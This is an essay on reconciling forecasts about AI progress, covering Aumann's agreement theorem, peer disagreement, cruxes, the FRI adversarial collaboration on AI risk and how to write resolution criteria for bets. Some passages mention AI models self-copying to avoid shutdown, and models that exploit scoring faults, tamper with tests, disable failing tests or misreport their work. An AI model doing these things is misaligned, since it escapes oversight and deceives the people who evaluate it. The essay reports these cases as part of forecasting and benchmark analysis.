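When neither side can show all of its evidence, the two might still reach agreement by comparing probabilities. Aumann proved that if two people have the same priors, meaning the same probabilities before seeing any private evidence, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. This holds even if their evidence is completely different. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

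To prove this, suppose it were common knowledge that the researcher says 60% and the skeptic says 11%. Their common knowledge leaves open a set of possibilities. The researcher's private evidence narrows this set to one part, and it is common knowledge that the researcher would say 60% whichever part it was. The event therefore has a 60% probability in every part, and so 60% over the whole set. The same argument for the skeptic gives 11%. Two people with the same priors can't assign the event different probabilities over the same set of possibilities, so the two forecasts can't both be common knowledge.

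Knowing each other's probabilities is not enough to make two people agree. In Aumann's counterexample, someone draws one of four cards numbered 1 to 4, and two people estimate the probability that it is a 1 or a 4. The first person learns whether the card is in the lower pair or the upper pair, and the second learns only whether it is the 4. If the card is a 1, the first person says 50%, the second says 33%, and each can work out the other's number. But the second person can't be sure that the first knows the second's number, because the card could be a 3, in which case the first couldn't tell whether that number was 33% or 100%.

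The two people now say their numbers aloud. When the second person says 33%, the first learns that the card isn't the 4. If it were the 3, the first person would now drop to 0%. The first person repeats 50% instead, so the second rules out the 3 and moves to 50% too. Under Aumann's conditions, then, one person can learn something when the other doesn't change their estimate. A researcher who hears the skeptic's 11%, thinks about it and still says 60% gives the skeptic reason to think that the list of failures contained nothing new.

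The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), write that someone's opinion is "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". If so, honest people who know each other's opinions should not keep disagreeing. But they also say this result needs many strong assumptions, and disputes about AI violate several of them.

The two sides often have different priors, one based on the history of electrification and the other on the history of AI benchmarks. Suppose the skeptic started at 11% and has no private evidence, while the researcher started at 33% and has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Their forecasts would be 11% and 60%, as before. If the researcher then shared all of this evidence and the skeptic believed it, the skeptic would move to 27% and the researcher would stay at 60%, so more than half of the gap would remain.

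Trust is often missing too. Aumann notes that people who trust each other make their probabilities common knowledge by telling them to each other. A skeptic who suspects that a company is talking up its products before a share sale doesn't know what the researcher really believes. The researcher may be just as unsure what a critic who has built a career on doubting AI really believes.

Each side must also think that the other handles evidence correctly. Aumann conceded that people who respect each other "disagree heartily about subjective probabilities", and suggested that they may suspect each other of the kind of systematic biases Kahneman and Tversky had described. Tversky had suggested to him in conversation that people may also ignore unpleasant information. Researchers and skeptics often accuse each other of both faults.

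A more ordinary obstacle is that people seldom go through the exchange. The theorem describes where the two sides end up after announcing and revising their probabilities, which may take many rounds. Usually, each side publishes one number and then defends it. The two sides may also interpret the event differently.

### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have asked the narrower question of how far two people should each revise their views on learning that they disagree, if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Philosophers call such people epistemic peers.

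Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues for giving both views equal weight. He imagines that you and a friend are equally good judges of horse races but name different winners. If you could reasonably be 70% confident in your own verdict each time you disagreed, then after many disagreements you could conclude that you were the better judge without ever checking who had won. Elga thinks this is absurd, and concludes that until you check the results, you should think yourself no more likely to be right than your friend.

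*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007) defends the equal weight view with a simple example. Two friends who often divide restaurant bills in their heads, and are usually about equally accurate, get $43 and $45. Each should now be about as confident in the other's answer as in their own. Christensen's rule is that you should judge who has probably made the mistake without relying on the reasoning in dispute. So the friend who got $43 can't dismiss $45 just because their own calculation gave a different answer. They could safely dismiss an answer of $450, which is more than the whole bill, because comparing a share with the total is a separate and very reliable check.

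Christensen also describes two weather forecasters with the same data and equally good records, one of whom gives rain a 55% chance and the other 45%. He thinks each should move toward the other, but he gives no formula for how far. If the skeptic and the researcher were in this position, the equal weight view would put them near 30% or 36%, depending on how they averaged their forecasts. Under Christensen's rule, the researcher also couldn't dismiss the skeptic just for saying 11%, but could discount a forecast that rested on a mistake anyone can check, such as the belief that no AI system can write a program of more than a thousand lines.

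Kelly objects that equal weight leaves the evidence itself out of the calculation. Suppose both forecasters have read the same test results, whose correct ratio is 6, and the skeptic has misread them. Under the equal weight view, the researcher should move as far as the skeptic does, despite having read the results correctly. Two people who have misread the evidence in the same way would also become justified in their mistake by meeting and finding that they agree.

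On Kelly's "total evidence view", both the original evidence and people's opinions about it count. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof that every colleague rejects. She should become less sure of it, since she might have made a mistake. But a valid proof is still very strong evidence, and a single colleague's doubts shouldn't reduce her confidence to 50%. As more people judge the matter independently, their opinions count for more, until they outweigh the original evidence almost completely. Opinions copied from others count for much less.

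Kelly's view is more useful to an outsider judging a dispute about AI when the evidence is public, because a reader who can check the test results and see that one forecaster misread them should not average in that forecaster's estimate. The equal weight view is better suited to evidence the reader can't assess, since the reader then has only the opinions of people who can. It is also a good safeguard for the two forecasters, because the one who has misread the evidence usually feels as sure as the other.

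But the invented skeptic and researcher have different evidence, so they are not peers in the philosophers' sense. Elga's rule for following a "guru" fits them better. If you trust someone's judgment but know something they don't, you should believe what they would believe if they knew it too. His example is a weather forecaster who gives rain a 5% chance without knowing that you have been seeding the clouds. A skeptic who fully trusts the researcher's judgment should therefore adopt the probability the researcher would give after learning about the failures. Learning about them would halve the researcher's odds from 1.5 to 0.75, which is a probability of 43%, the same answer as before.

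Elga admits that complete trust of this kind is rarely justified. He also thinks people in messy real disputes seldom count each other as peers, even when they respect each other's intelligence. His example is two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so each thinks the other is wrong about most of the questions relevant to abortion.

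Disputes about AI also involve linked disagreements. Someone who expects the 500-hour project to fail probably also thinks that benchmarks overstate AI systems' abilities and that METR's trend will slow down. Each side may judge the other's answers to these questions by its own opinions and then conclude that the other is a poor judge, which is very close to the reasoning about horse races that Elga calls absurd. Questions that events have already settled don't have this problem. If a researcher discounts a skeptic for having been wrong about the Olympiad gold medal, the skeptic at least accepts the result.

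### Who sees the difficulties

How much weight an optimistic report deserves depends partly on its source's relationship to the technology. MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, argues that the people who build a technology can be less confident in it than the people who use it. In his work on the accuracy of nuclear missiles, the engineers closest to the guidance systems knew how uncertain the accuracy figures were. People who relied on the missiles without producing those figures were more confident, and opponents of the missiles, such as supporters of bomber aircraft, had the most doubts. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the confident users form the trough in the middle.

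The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent years studying physicists searching for gravitational waves, similarly observed that "distance lends enchantment". Scientists at the center of a field remember the failed runs and judgment calls behind a result. Those details get lost as the result spreads to other scientists, textbooks and newspapers, so people further away tend to be more certain of it.

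If AI fits this pattern, engineers who repair AI agents every day should see the most difficulties, executives and investors should see fewer, and critics outside the industry should also be doubtful. Some of the evidence is consistent with this. Company leaders have been more optimistic than almost any other group of forecasters. Karpathy, who has worked on both self-driving cars and AI agents, expected AGI to take a decade.

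Other evidence doesn't fit. Anthropic employees, who were as close to the work as anyone, guessed that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. The developers in METR's trial thought that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. AI specialists in the 2022 tournament expected faster progress than superforecasters did and were closer to the truth.

The poor fit probably has two causes. First, the engineers who design a guidance system choose its parts and know where its errors come from, whereas the developers of a language model learn much of what it can do by testing it, as outsiders do a few months later. Second, MacKenzie's pattern is about confidence in an existing technology, while the skeptic and the researcher are arguing about a future one. An engineer may know better than anyone how often today's agents fail and still expect next year's to fail much less. The trough may therefore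 describe how people see the amount of work remaining but be a poor guide to how they see the rate of progress.

An outsider can still try to estimate how often a project that is going to fail would get a glowing report. Suppose an executive would call the results very promising 95% of the time if the project were going to succeed and 80% of the time if it weren't, because optimism is part of the job. The ratio of those two rates is about 1.2, which combines with the skeptic's evidence to give a 13% probability of success. An engineer who spends each day on the agents' failures might say the same thing only 60% of the time before a success and 15% before a failure. That ratio is 4, which raises the combined probability to 33%, even though the engineer is less enthusiastic than the executive.

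## Finding the questions on which the two sides part

Combining two forecasts produces a single number but doesn't explain why they differ. It can be more useful to look for a crux, a question whose answer would change what at least one side believes about the main dispute, because somebody can then try to answer it. Many heated questions are not cruxes. In the invented example, the skeptic and the researcher might argue about whether AI systems really understand code. If the skeptic would still say 11% and the researcher 60% whatever the answer, that question is not a crux in their disagreement about the 500-hour project.

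### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, an American nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, developed a procedure called "double crux". Two people who disagree look for a claim that both their opinions depend on and that only one of them believes.

1. The two people state their disagreement precisely enough that they have the same event in mind.
2. Each lists the reasons for their own opinion and asks of each reason, "If I found out this was wrong, would I change my mind?" They keep only the reasons for which the answer is yes.
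3. They compare lists and look for a claim that matters to both and on which they disagree.
4. Each says what they would think if the claim were true and what they would think if it were false, to check that it really matters.
5. They look for evidence about the claim. If it is still too broad to settle, they treat it as the new disagreement and start again.

Suppose the invented skeptic lists slow code reviewers and systems that lose track of what the client asked for. We remove slow reviewers at the second step, because one patient client is enough for the event to happen. The researcher lists the rising time horizon and an internal system that has coped well with changing instructions. Both forecasts then depend partly on whether AI systems can keep up with a client's changing requirements over a long project.

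The procedure works best when an opinion rests on one or two claims. Someone with ten weak reasons might not change their mind over any one of them, and so would cross out all ten at the second step. Using probabilities avoids this problem, because a claim can count as a crux if it would change the forecast without reversing it.

### A crux with numbers

Let C be the claim that, by the end of 2027, an AI system working alone will complete at least half of a set of 100-hour software projects whose clients change the requirements partway through. Both C and the probabilities in the table are invented.

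| | Skeptic | Researcher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of C | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| Probability of the 500-hour project now | 11% | 60% | 49 points |
| The same if C holds | 35% | 70% | 35 points |
| The same if C fails | 5% | 20% | 15 points |

Each person's current forecast is an average of the last two rows, weighted by that person's probability for C. This gives 0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 5% = 11% for the skeptic and 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60% for the researcher.

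The gap narrows whichever way C turns out. The skeptic thinks C will probably fail and so expects an average gap of 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 15 = 19 points, while the researcher expects 31. Each expects their own forecast to stay the same on average, since otherwise they should change it now, so each expects the other's to move. The skeptic, now at 11%, expects the researcher's forecast to fall to 30% on average. The researcher, now at 60%, expects the skeptic's to rise to 29% on average.

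This narrowing depends on their disagreement about C. Suppose both gave some other question a 50% chance of a yes. A yes would move the skeptic to 17% and the researcher to 90%, while a no would move them to 5% and 30%. The gap would be 73 points after a yes and 25 after a no, which averages 49, the same as now. The same holds for any question to which both sides give the same probability. Both may learn a lot from the answer, but they can't expect it to narrow the gap between them.

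Even when the two sides disagree about a question, its answer may not bear on their forecasts of AI progress. The researcher might give an 80% chance, and the skeptic 20%, that some company will announce in 2027 that it has built AGI. If both regard such announcements as advertising, the answer won't change either forecast.

If C holds, the two sides still disagree by 35 points, because the skeptic considers success at 100 hours weaker evidence of success at 500 hours than the researcher does. They would then need another question, perhaps about how fast hidden errors build up as projects get longer. If C fails, they end up much closer, at 5% and 20%. They would know whether C held by the end of 2027, a year before the deadline.

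### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

The most thorough attempt to find cruxes about AI took place in April and May 2023, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year.

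The project used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The organizers found the eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, through recommendations that began with staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. "Skeptic" here means someone who doubts the catastrophe, rather than someone who expects slow progress. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned group.

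The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On the calls, each summarized the other's view before the two looked for cruxes. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas. The organizers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and four into questions for more careful forecasts of about an hour each. For every question, participants gave the probability of a yes and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The organizers used those two figures and the original forecast to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no.

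After all this, the skeptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring, shortly after the release of GPT-4, so the discussions themselves may have changed the forecasts even less than the medians suggest. The two groups still didn't overlap, since the most worried skeptic said 2% and the least worried concerned participant said 2.4%.

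Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the disagreement. In a final survey, each group described the other's best arguments much as that group did itself. Seven of the eleven skeptics and six of the eleven concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other side. Some complained of being misunderstood, and people can summarize an argument well without understanding it deeply, but Rosenberg and colleagues reasonably conclude that explaining the arguments again would not have closed the gap.

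### Measuring what a question is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues used two measures to rank the questions. One is value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their own belief. In their example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If AI does show this, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Learning the answer would improve her expected logarithmic score on the catastrophe question from 0.500 to 0.490. Learning whether the catastrophe will happen would improve the score to zero, so the question about AI provides about 2% of the maximum possible improvement.

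By the same calculation, the invented claim C is worth about 17% of the maximum to the skeptic and 13% to the researcher. Even the most informative real question was worth less, at 5.3% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median skeptic.

Value of discrimination measures how much the answer to a question would narrow or widen the disagreement between two people. Suppose Alice gives catastrophe a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%, but both would say 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and under 1% if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so finding out would remove almost all of their disagreement. The study calls a question like this a convergent crux, and uses "divergent crux" for a question whose answer is likely to widen the gap.

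The table gives the groups' median answers for some of the study's questions. Each figure is a separate median, so a row does not describe any one participant.

| Event by 2030 | Probability, concerned | Probability, skeptics | Catastrophe if yes / no, concerned | Catastrophe if yes / no, skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
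| Respected AI alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers declare war on each other | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| American economic growth averages over 4% | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

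The question about METR, then called ARC Evals, was the best convergent crux. Learning the answer would reduce the disagreement between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would move them. The concerned participants would be somewhat reassured if several more years passed without one.

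Most of the other good questions mattered to only one side. The concerned group's best questions tended to be about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the skeptics' tended to be about deadly technologies and AI systems that seek power. Learning more about one group's main uncertainty would therefore often not change the other group's views.

Both groups also put great weight on whether people they trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because such people would probably have learned something important. That is sensible, but it makes for a disappointing crux, because a skeptic can only investigate whether superforecasters will change their minds in 2029 by looking for whatever would change them, and finding that was already the problem.

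Several popular topics turned out to be nearly useless as cruxes. Faster American economic growth would not have changed the median person's view in either group. The mathematics question is another example. The concerned group gave the event a 10% chance, and the skeptics gave it 20%. If the proofs of 2026 meet the question's criteria, the event has happened years early. That would surprise both groups, but by their own 2023 estimates it should hardly change their views on catastrophe.

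### Why the near-term questions settled so little

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several explanations. One is that 2100 is a long way off, so events before 2030 can't reveal much. Another is that a skeptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect a 20% chance of learning something that raises it to 1%, because that possibility alone would make the forecast 0.2%. The chance of learning such a thing can be at most 10%. The two groups' final medians are also far apart. In odds, 20% is about 200 times 0.12%, so only extremely strong evidence could move a skeptic to the other group's median.

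Neither problem is serious for the 500-hour project, because its deadline is near and the researcher's odds are only about twelve times the skeptic's. The study is therefore a poor guide to how much a good crux could help in a dispute about the next two years, though it is a reason not to expect much from conversation alone.

The participants may also have missed better questions, and the organizers didn't ask how forecasts would change if several surprising things happened together. Participants could interpret the same question differently. A concerned participant who hears that an AI system "resisted shutdown" may picture it defying a government, while a skeptic may picture a laboratory test that meets the criteria on a technicality.

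Conditional forecasts are also tricky because the condition can be evidence about what caused it. If the US passes strict AI rules by 2030, the rules may reduce the danger, but their passage may also mean that something frightening happened first. Someone who says the risk is higher if the rules pass need not think the rules do harm. In the invented example, the skeptic might give the project a lower chance if clients start writing much more detailed specifications. The specifications would help, but clients may be writing them because AI systems keep failing without them. The two sides should agree beforehand to forecast what they would believe if they learned that the condition had been met, taking into account what may have caused it.

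The numbers behind the rankings are also unreliable. One question was about "escalating warning shots", two AI disasters with large and growing death tolls. In the quick version, the concerned group's median probability of catastrophe was 37% if this happened and 23% if it didn't. In the careful version, the figures were 17% and 23%, so the same sort of event now lowered the estimate instead of raising it. More thought, a different wording or different respondents could each explain the reversal. A ranking based on ten-minute guesses by eleven people a side is better suited to discarding hopeless questions than to choosing between two good ones.

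This question also shows that a dramatic event may be a poor crux if it is very unlikely. The skeptics said such disasters would raise their forecast about tenfold, but gave them only around a 0.25% chance of happening. The organizers called such events "red flags" rather than cruxes, which must be reasonably likely as well as important.

The two groups differed more clearly about the years after 2030. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Yet they gave fairly similar probabilities of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, 40% and 30%. Part of the dispute about catastrophe was therefore about timing after all, though the difference was centuries rather than the two years in the invented example.

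The groups also had different worldviews. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants thought of how humans had driven many large animals to extinction, and they were more willing to trust an argument with many theoretical steps. It is hard to see what could happen by 2030 to settle this disagreement.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found a similar pattern without bringing anyone together. They used several language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The two sides disagreed mostly about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about present facts. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI can't be controlled, largely agree about today's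 systems but disagree about how fast those systems will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

They separate root disagreements from derivative ones, which would disappear if the root were settled, and this helps in looking for cruxes. For example, a skeptic and a researcher may argue about benchmarks, client trust and deadlines when all three arguments come from one disagreement about whether AI systems notice their own mistakes. They also found that 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise. About a third of causal claims were unstated, compared with 5% of forecasts. People say what they expect more often than they say why, so the double crux step that asks for reasons is useful. However, models reconstructed the unstated premises, and the speakers might reject them if asked.

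### Two disputes that shrank or moved

In June 2025, Bankless' *AI DEBATE* presented Kokotajlo and Narayanan as defenders of two opposing visions, runaway superintelligence and normal technology. The following month, authors from both camps attended a two-day workshop where they looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the two groups wrote with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, sets out what they agreed on.

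They all thought it possible that AI systems would beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They also agreed that, at the end of 2029, AI systems might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website. None of them thought "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best people can do in front of a computer, was more likely than not to arrive before 2029. The three *AI 2027* authors gave medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view of AI as a normal technology would have failed if strong AGI were developed and deployed within a decade.

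The remaining dispute was smaller and clearer. Both sides think benchmark scores overstate how useful a system is at work, but they disagree about how much. *AI 2027* predicts that the reliability problems will disappear plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to last much longer. Once AI systems can do AI research, *AI 2027* predicts that progress will speed up enormously, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for real-world experience to hold it back. They say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

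This agreement makes benchmark scores a bad crux, because both sides already expect them to rise. Some of the agreement may also be weaker than it looks. Someone who gives an event a 15% chance and someone who gives it 85% can both call it possible, and both can say they wouldn't be "that surprised" by a failure in 2029. The two sides would have learned more about each other's views by giving probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has a section on why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find. The joint article identifies a period in which the two very different theories predict much the same thing, but it doesn't offer a middle ground between them.

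A prediction that opponents agree on can still be wrong. The authors all wrote that, before strong AGI, AI would not be able to work by itself for long periods. In 2026, research agents worked almost unaided for days on open questions, though reviewers rejected the papers they produced. This contradicts the prediction only if a system can count as able to work by itself without producing good work. The 500-hour project does require good work, so the skeptic and the researcher would still have something to argue about.

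The November 2026 conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil was also less of a debate than Patel had expected. In 2025, according to Metacast, Erdil expected AGI in 2045 or later, and by November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040. He had also moved from thinking runaway improvement implausible to giving it a 10–20% chance. Evidence with a likelihood ratio between 4 and 9 would raise that to 50%. The invented skeptic would need stronger evidence to reach the researcher's 60%.

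Erdil named as their main crux whether to expect a "software-only singularity", in which research might advance ten years in six months without more computing power or data. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems will probably take over all AI research in 2027, or perhaps a year or two later, and that progress will then more likely than not accelerate a great deal. If he gave the first step an 80% chance by 2029, he would have to give the acceleration at least a 63% chance of following for the two together to reach 50%. Erdil could accept the 80% and still reject Kokotajlo's conclusion, so evidence that AI is doing more research would not settle their disagreement by itself.

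The two sides also disagreed about how well AI systems would treat humans once they outnumber and outthink us, and about how much the good behavior of today's systems can help predict this. A forecast about engineering difficulty has no bearing on either question, and people who agreed on every date could still disagree about both.

Their predictions for 2027 are an uneven test, because Kokotajlo's requires a much larger advance. Erdil expects systems that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, which presumably could do both. If the systems can do these things and no more, Erdil will look right, and if they can't, both will have expected too much.

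It isn't clear what changed Erdil's view. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, in the weeks before the episode, METR's study of Anthropic led many people to reconsider their forecast dates. A useful crux should work this way, with one measurement changing many forecasts at once. But the same post has a section on the many who remained skeptical, so the measurement was evidently not a crux for everyone.

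### Agreeing about AI and disagreeing about the economy

A crux has to concern the event in dispute, but people often look for it elsewhere. Arguments about whether AI will transform the economy tend to become arguments about how capable AI will be. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about AI's capabilities. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 ordinary Americans between October 2025 and February 2026.

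Participants forecast the economy under several scenarios for AI progress by 2030, including a "rapid" one in which AI systems surpass people at many kinds of intellectual work. Using scenarios splits the variance (spread) of the forecasts into a part that comes from disagreement about which scenario will happen and a part that remains when everyone assumes the same one. Only 5.2% of the variance came from disagreement about AI's capabilities, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026).

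For example, suppose forecasts of annual growth average 2% if AI progress is slow and 3% if it is rapid, and the two scenarios are equally likely. The difference between scenarios then contributes a variance of 0.25. If individual forecasts within each scenario typically differ from that scenario's average by two percentage points, they contribute a variance of 4. The scenarios then account for about 6% of the total variance, so learning which one was coming would hardly reduce the disagreement.

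The median respondent in every group in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected large advances in AI by 2030 but annual economic growth of only 2.5%, compared with official and private baselines of about 2%. Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5% by 2050, though they also expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall to 55%, or about 10 million fewer jobs. According to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, only people in the AI industry expected growth above 4% in that scenario. Both groups were imagining the same AI but disagreed about what firms, workers and governments would do with it.

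The invented claim C would be a poor choice for that argument. If an AI system completed half of the 100-hour projects, the skeptic's and the researcher's forecasts for the 500-hour project would get closer, but an economist who expects 2.5% growth might not change that forecast at all. A better question for the economist would be how much output grows at the firms that already use AI agents most heavily, and whether those firms achieve that growth with fewer people.

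## Writing tests and bets that both sides accept

A crux is useful only if both sides will later agree on how it turned out. Forecasters therefore write resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether an event has happened, before anyone knows the answer. Even honest people can easily get these criteria wrong, because each person interprets vague wording to fit the case they have in mind.

In the invented example, the skeptic and the researcher first agree on the sentence "By the end of 2028, AI will be able to do a three-month software project on its own." In January 2029 the researcher points to a system that translated a large program into another language while one engineer supervised. The skeptic answers that an engineer was involved, that the old program served as a complete specification, and that the same system failed at forty other projects. Both readings are reasonable because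 the sentence doesn't cover supervision, existing specifications, or how often the system must succeed.

### Repairing the question

The table shows a repaired version, which is also invented.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI system delivers a software project, and the client accepts it in writing |
| Projects | By June 2028, three independent engineers choose ten projects that would each take about 500 hours for a skilled engineer who knows the client's systems. Each project starts from a written request, with no old program to copy |
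| Threshold | Clients accept at least one of the ten, with one attempt at each |
| Set-up | Any model and supporting software, unchanged during the test, at up to $75,000 a project |
| Human help | The client may answer the system's questions about what the program should do. Nobody may suggest a method or write or repair code |
| Partial success | A project fails if the client accepts only part of it, or accepts it only after a person repairs it |
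| Cheating | An attempt fails if the system tampers with tests, obtains a hidden solution or misreports its work |
| Deadline | Delivery by midnight UTC on December 31, 2028. Clients decide by January 31, 2029 |
| Source | The clients' signed decisions and complete logs of what the system did |
| Judge | Three named people whom both sides trust decide by majority vote before April 2029 |

The new wording drops "able to" because people can keep arguing about what a system could have done. The client may answer the system's questions because a human contractor could ask questions too. The cost limit equals the project's labor cost at METR's assumed wage.

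Both sides now have to forecast again, since 11% and 60% were answers to a looser question. An 11% chance for each project, for example, becomes a 69% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. If the skeptic's main doubt is whether AI systems can do such work dependably, the two can add a second question with the same rules that requires success on at least eight projects. They can also add one about translating existing programs, since asking several questions is often easier than negotiating one that covers the whole disagreement.

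### Faulty tasks, set-ups and scores

A test can have clear rules and still contain bad tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 faults in real software for models to fix, with tests that check each fix. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions, so an engineer who fixed all 500 faults correctly could score as low as 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise scores without any gain in skill. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and found flawed tasks there too.

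Tests can also be too lenient. APPS, a set of programming problems, sometimes passed incorrect code, as the AI researcher Matthew Barnett discovered after using it in a bet. For the invented question, the engineers who choose the projects should check that each request is possible, and the judges should be able to replace a faulty project before any system attempts it. If the judges could drop projects after seeing the results, the losing side would find faults in the projects that went against it.

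Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model information and carries out its actions. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing context. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare the model with others. If two people had bet on whether any model would pass 90% in 2026 but had not named a harness, both could have claimed to win. The invented question allows any harness because it is about what AI systems can do, but a question about which model is best would need the same harness for all of them.

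The largest discrepancy comes from how cheating is scored, such as when a model exploits a fault in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR's June 2026 estimate of the 50% time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours with cheating counted as success. An intermediate treatment gave 71 hours. The lowest and highest figures are about 4.6 doublings apart, or 18 months of progress at four months per doubling. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. In a bet on whether a model would reach 50 hours in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol would have qualified under the two higher estimates but not with cheating counted as failure.

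It can be hard to say what counts as cheating. Professional engineers use free code libraries, so the invented question allows any library that a contractor could legally use. But a client may accept a program without noticing that the system disabled a failing test, so the judges need the logs as well as the client's signature.

### A survey question that changed its meaning

A small change of wording can change what a result means, as it did with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" best described AI progress. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the panel's report at first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes the question and objects that a predicted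 share of votes isn't a probability.

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. The expert thinks 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 15% would choose it if it didn't. The expected share is then 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%, or about 22%, more than twice the expert's probability. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report, but it is still unclear which question each expert had in mind, and one panelist later said he had misread the question.

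The institute sensibly asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count how the panel voted. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a later survey kept the panel as judge but asked for the probability that more than half the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. This wording is much better, although a forecast still depends on beliefs about both AI and the panel.

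### Naming the judge and the data

Two judges can read the same event differently even when the contract is detailed. In 2025 Time magazine named the "architects of AI" its Person of the Year. interest.co.nz reports that two large prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, both ruled that AI itself had not won but disagreed about whether the industry's leaders had. Bets on Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, won on Kalshi and lost on Polymarket.

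*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) shows how many details two sides can settle beforehand. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US economic output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. Measuring from the peak means that a recovery from a deep recession doesn't count. The terms name the exact government data series and count only humans as people, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

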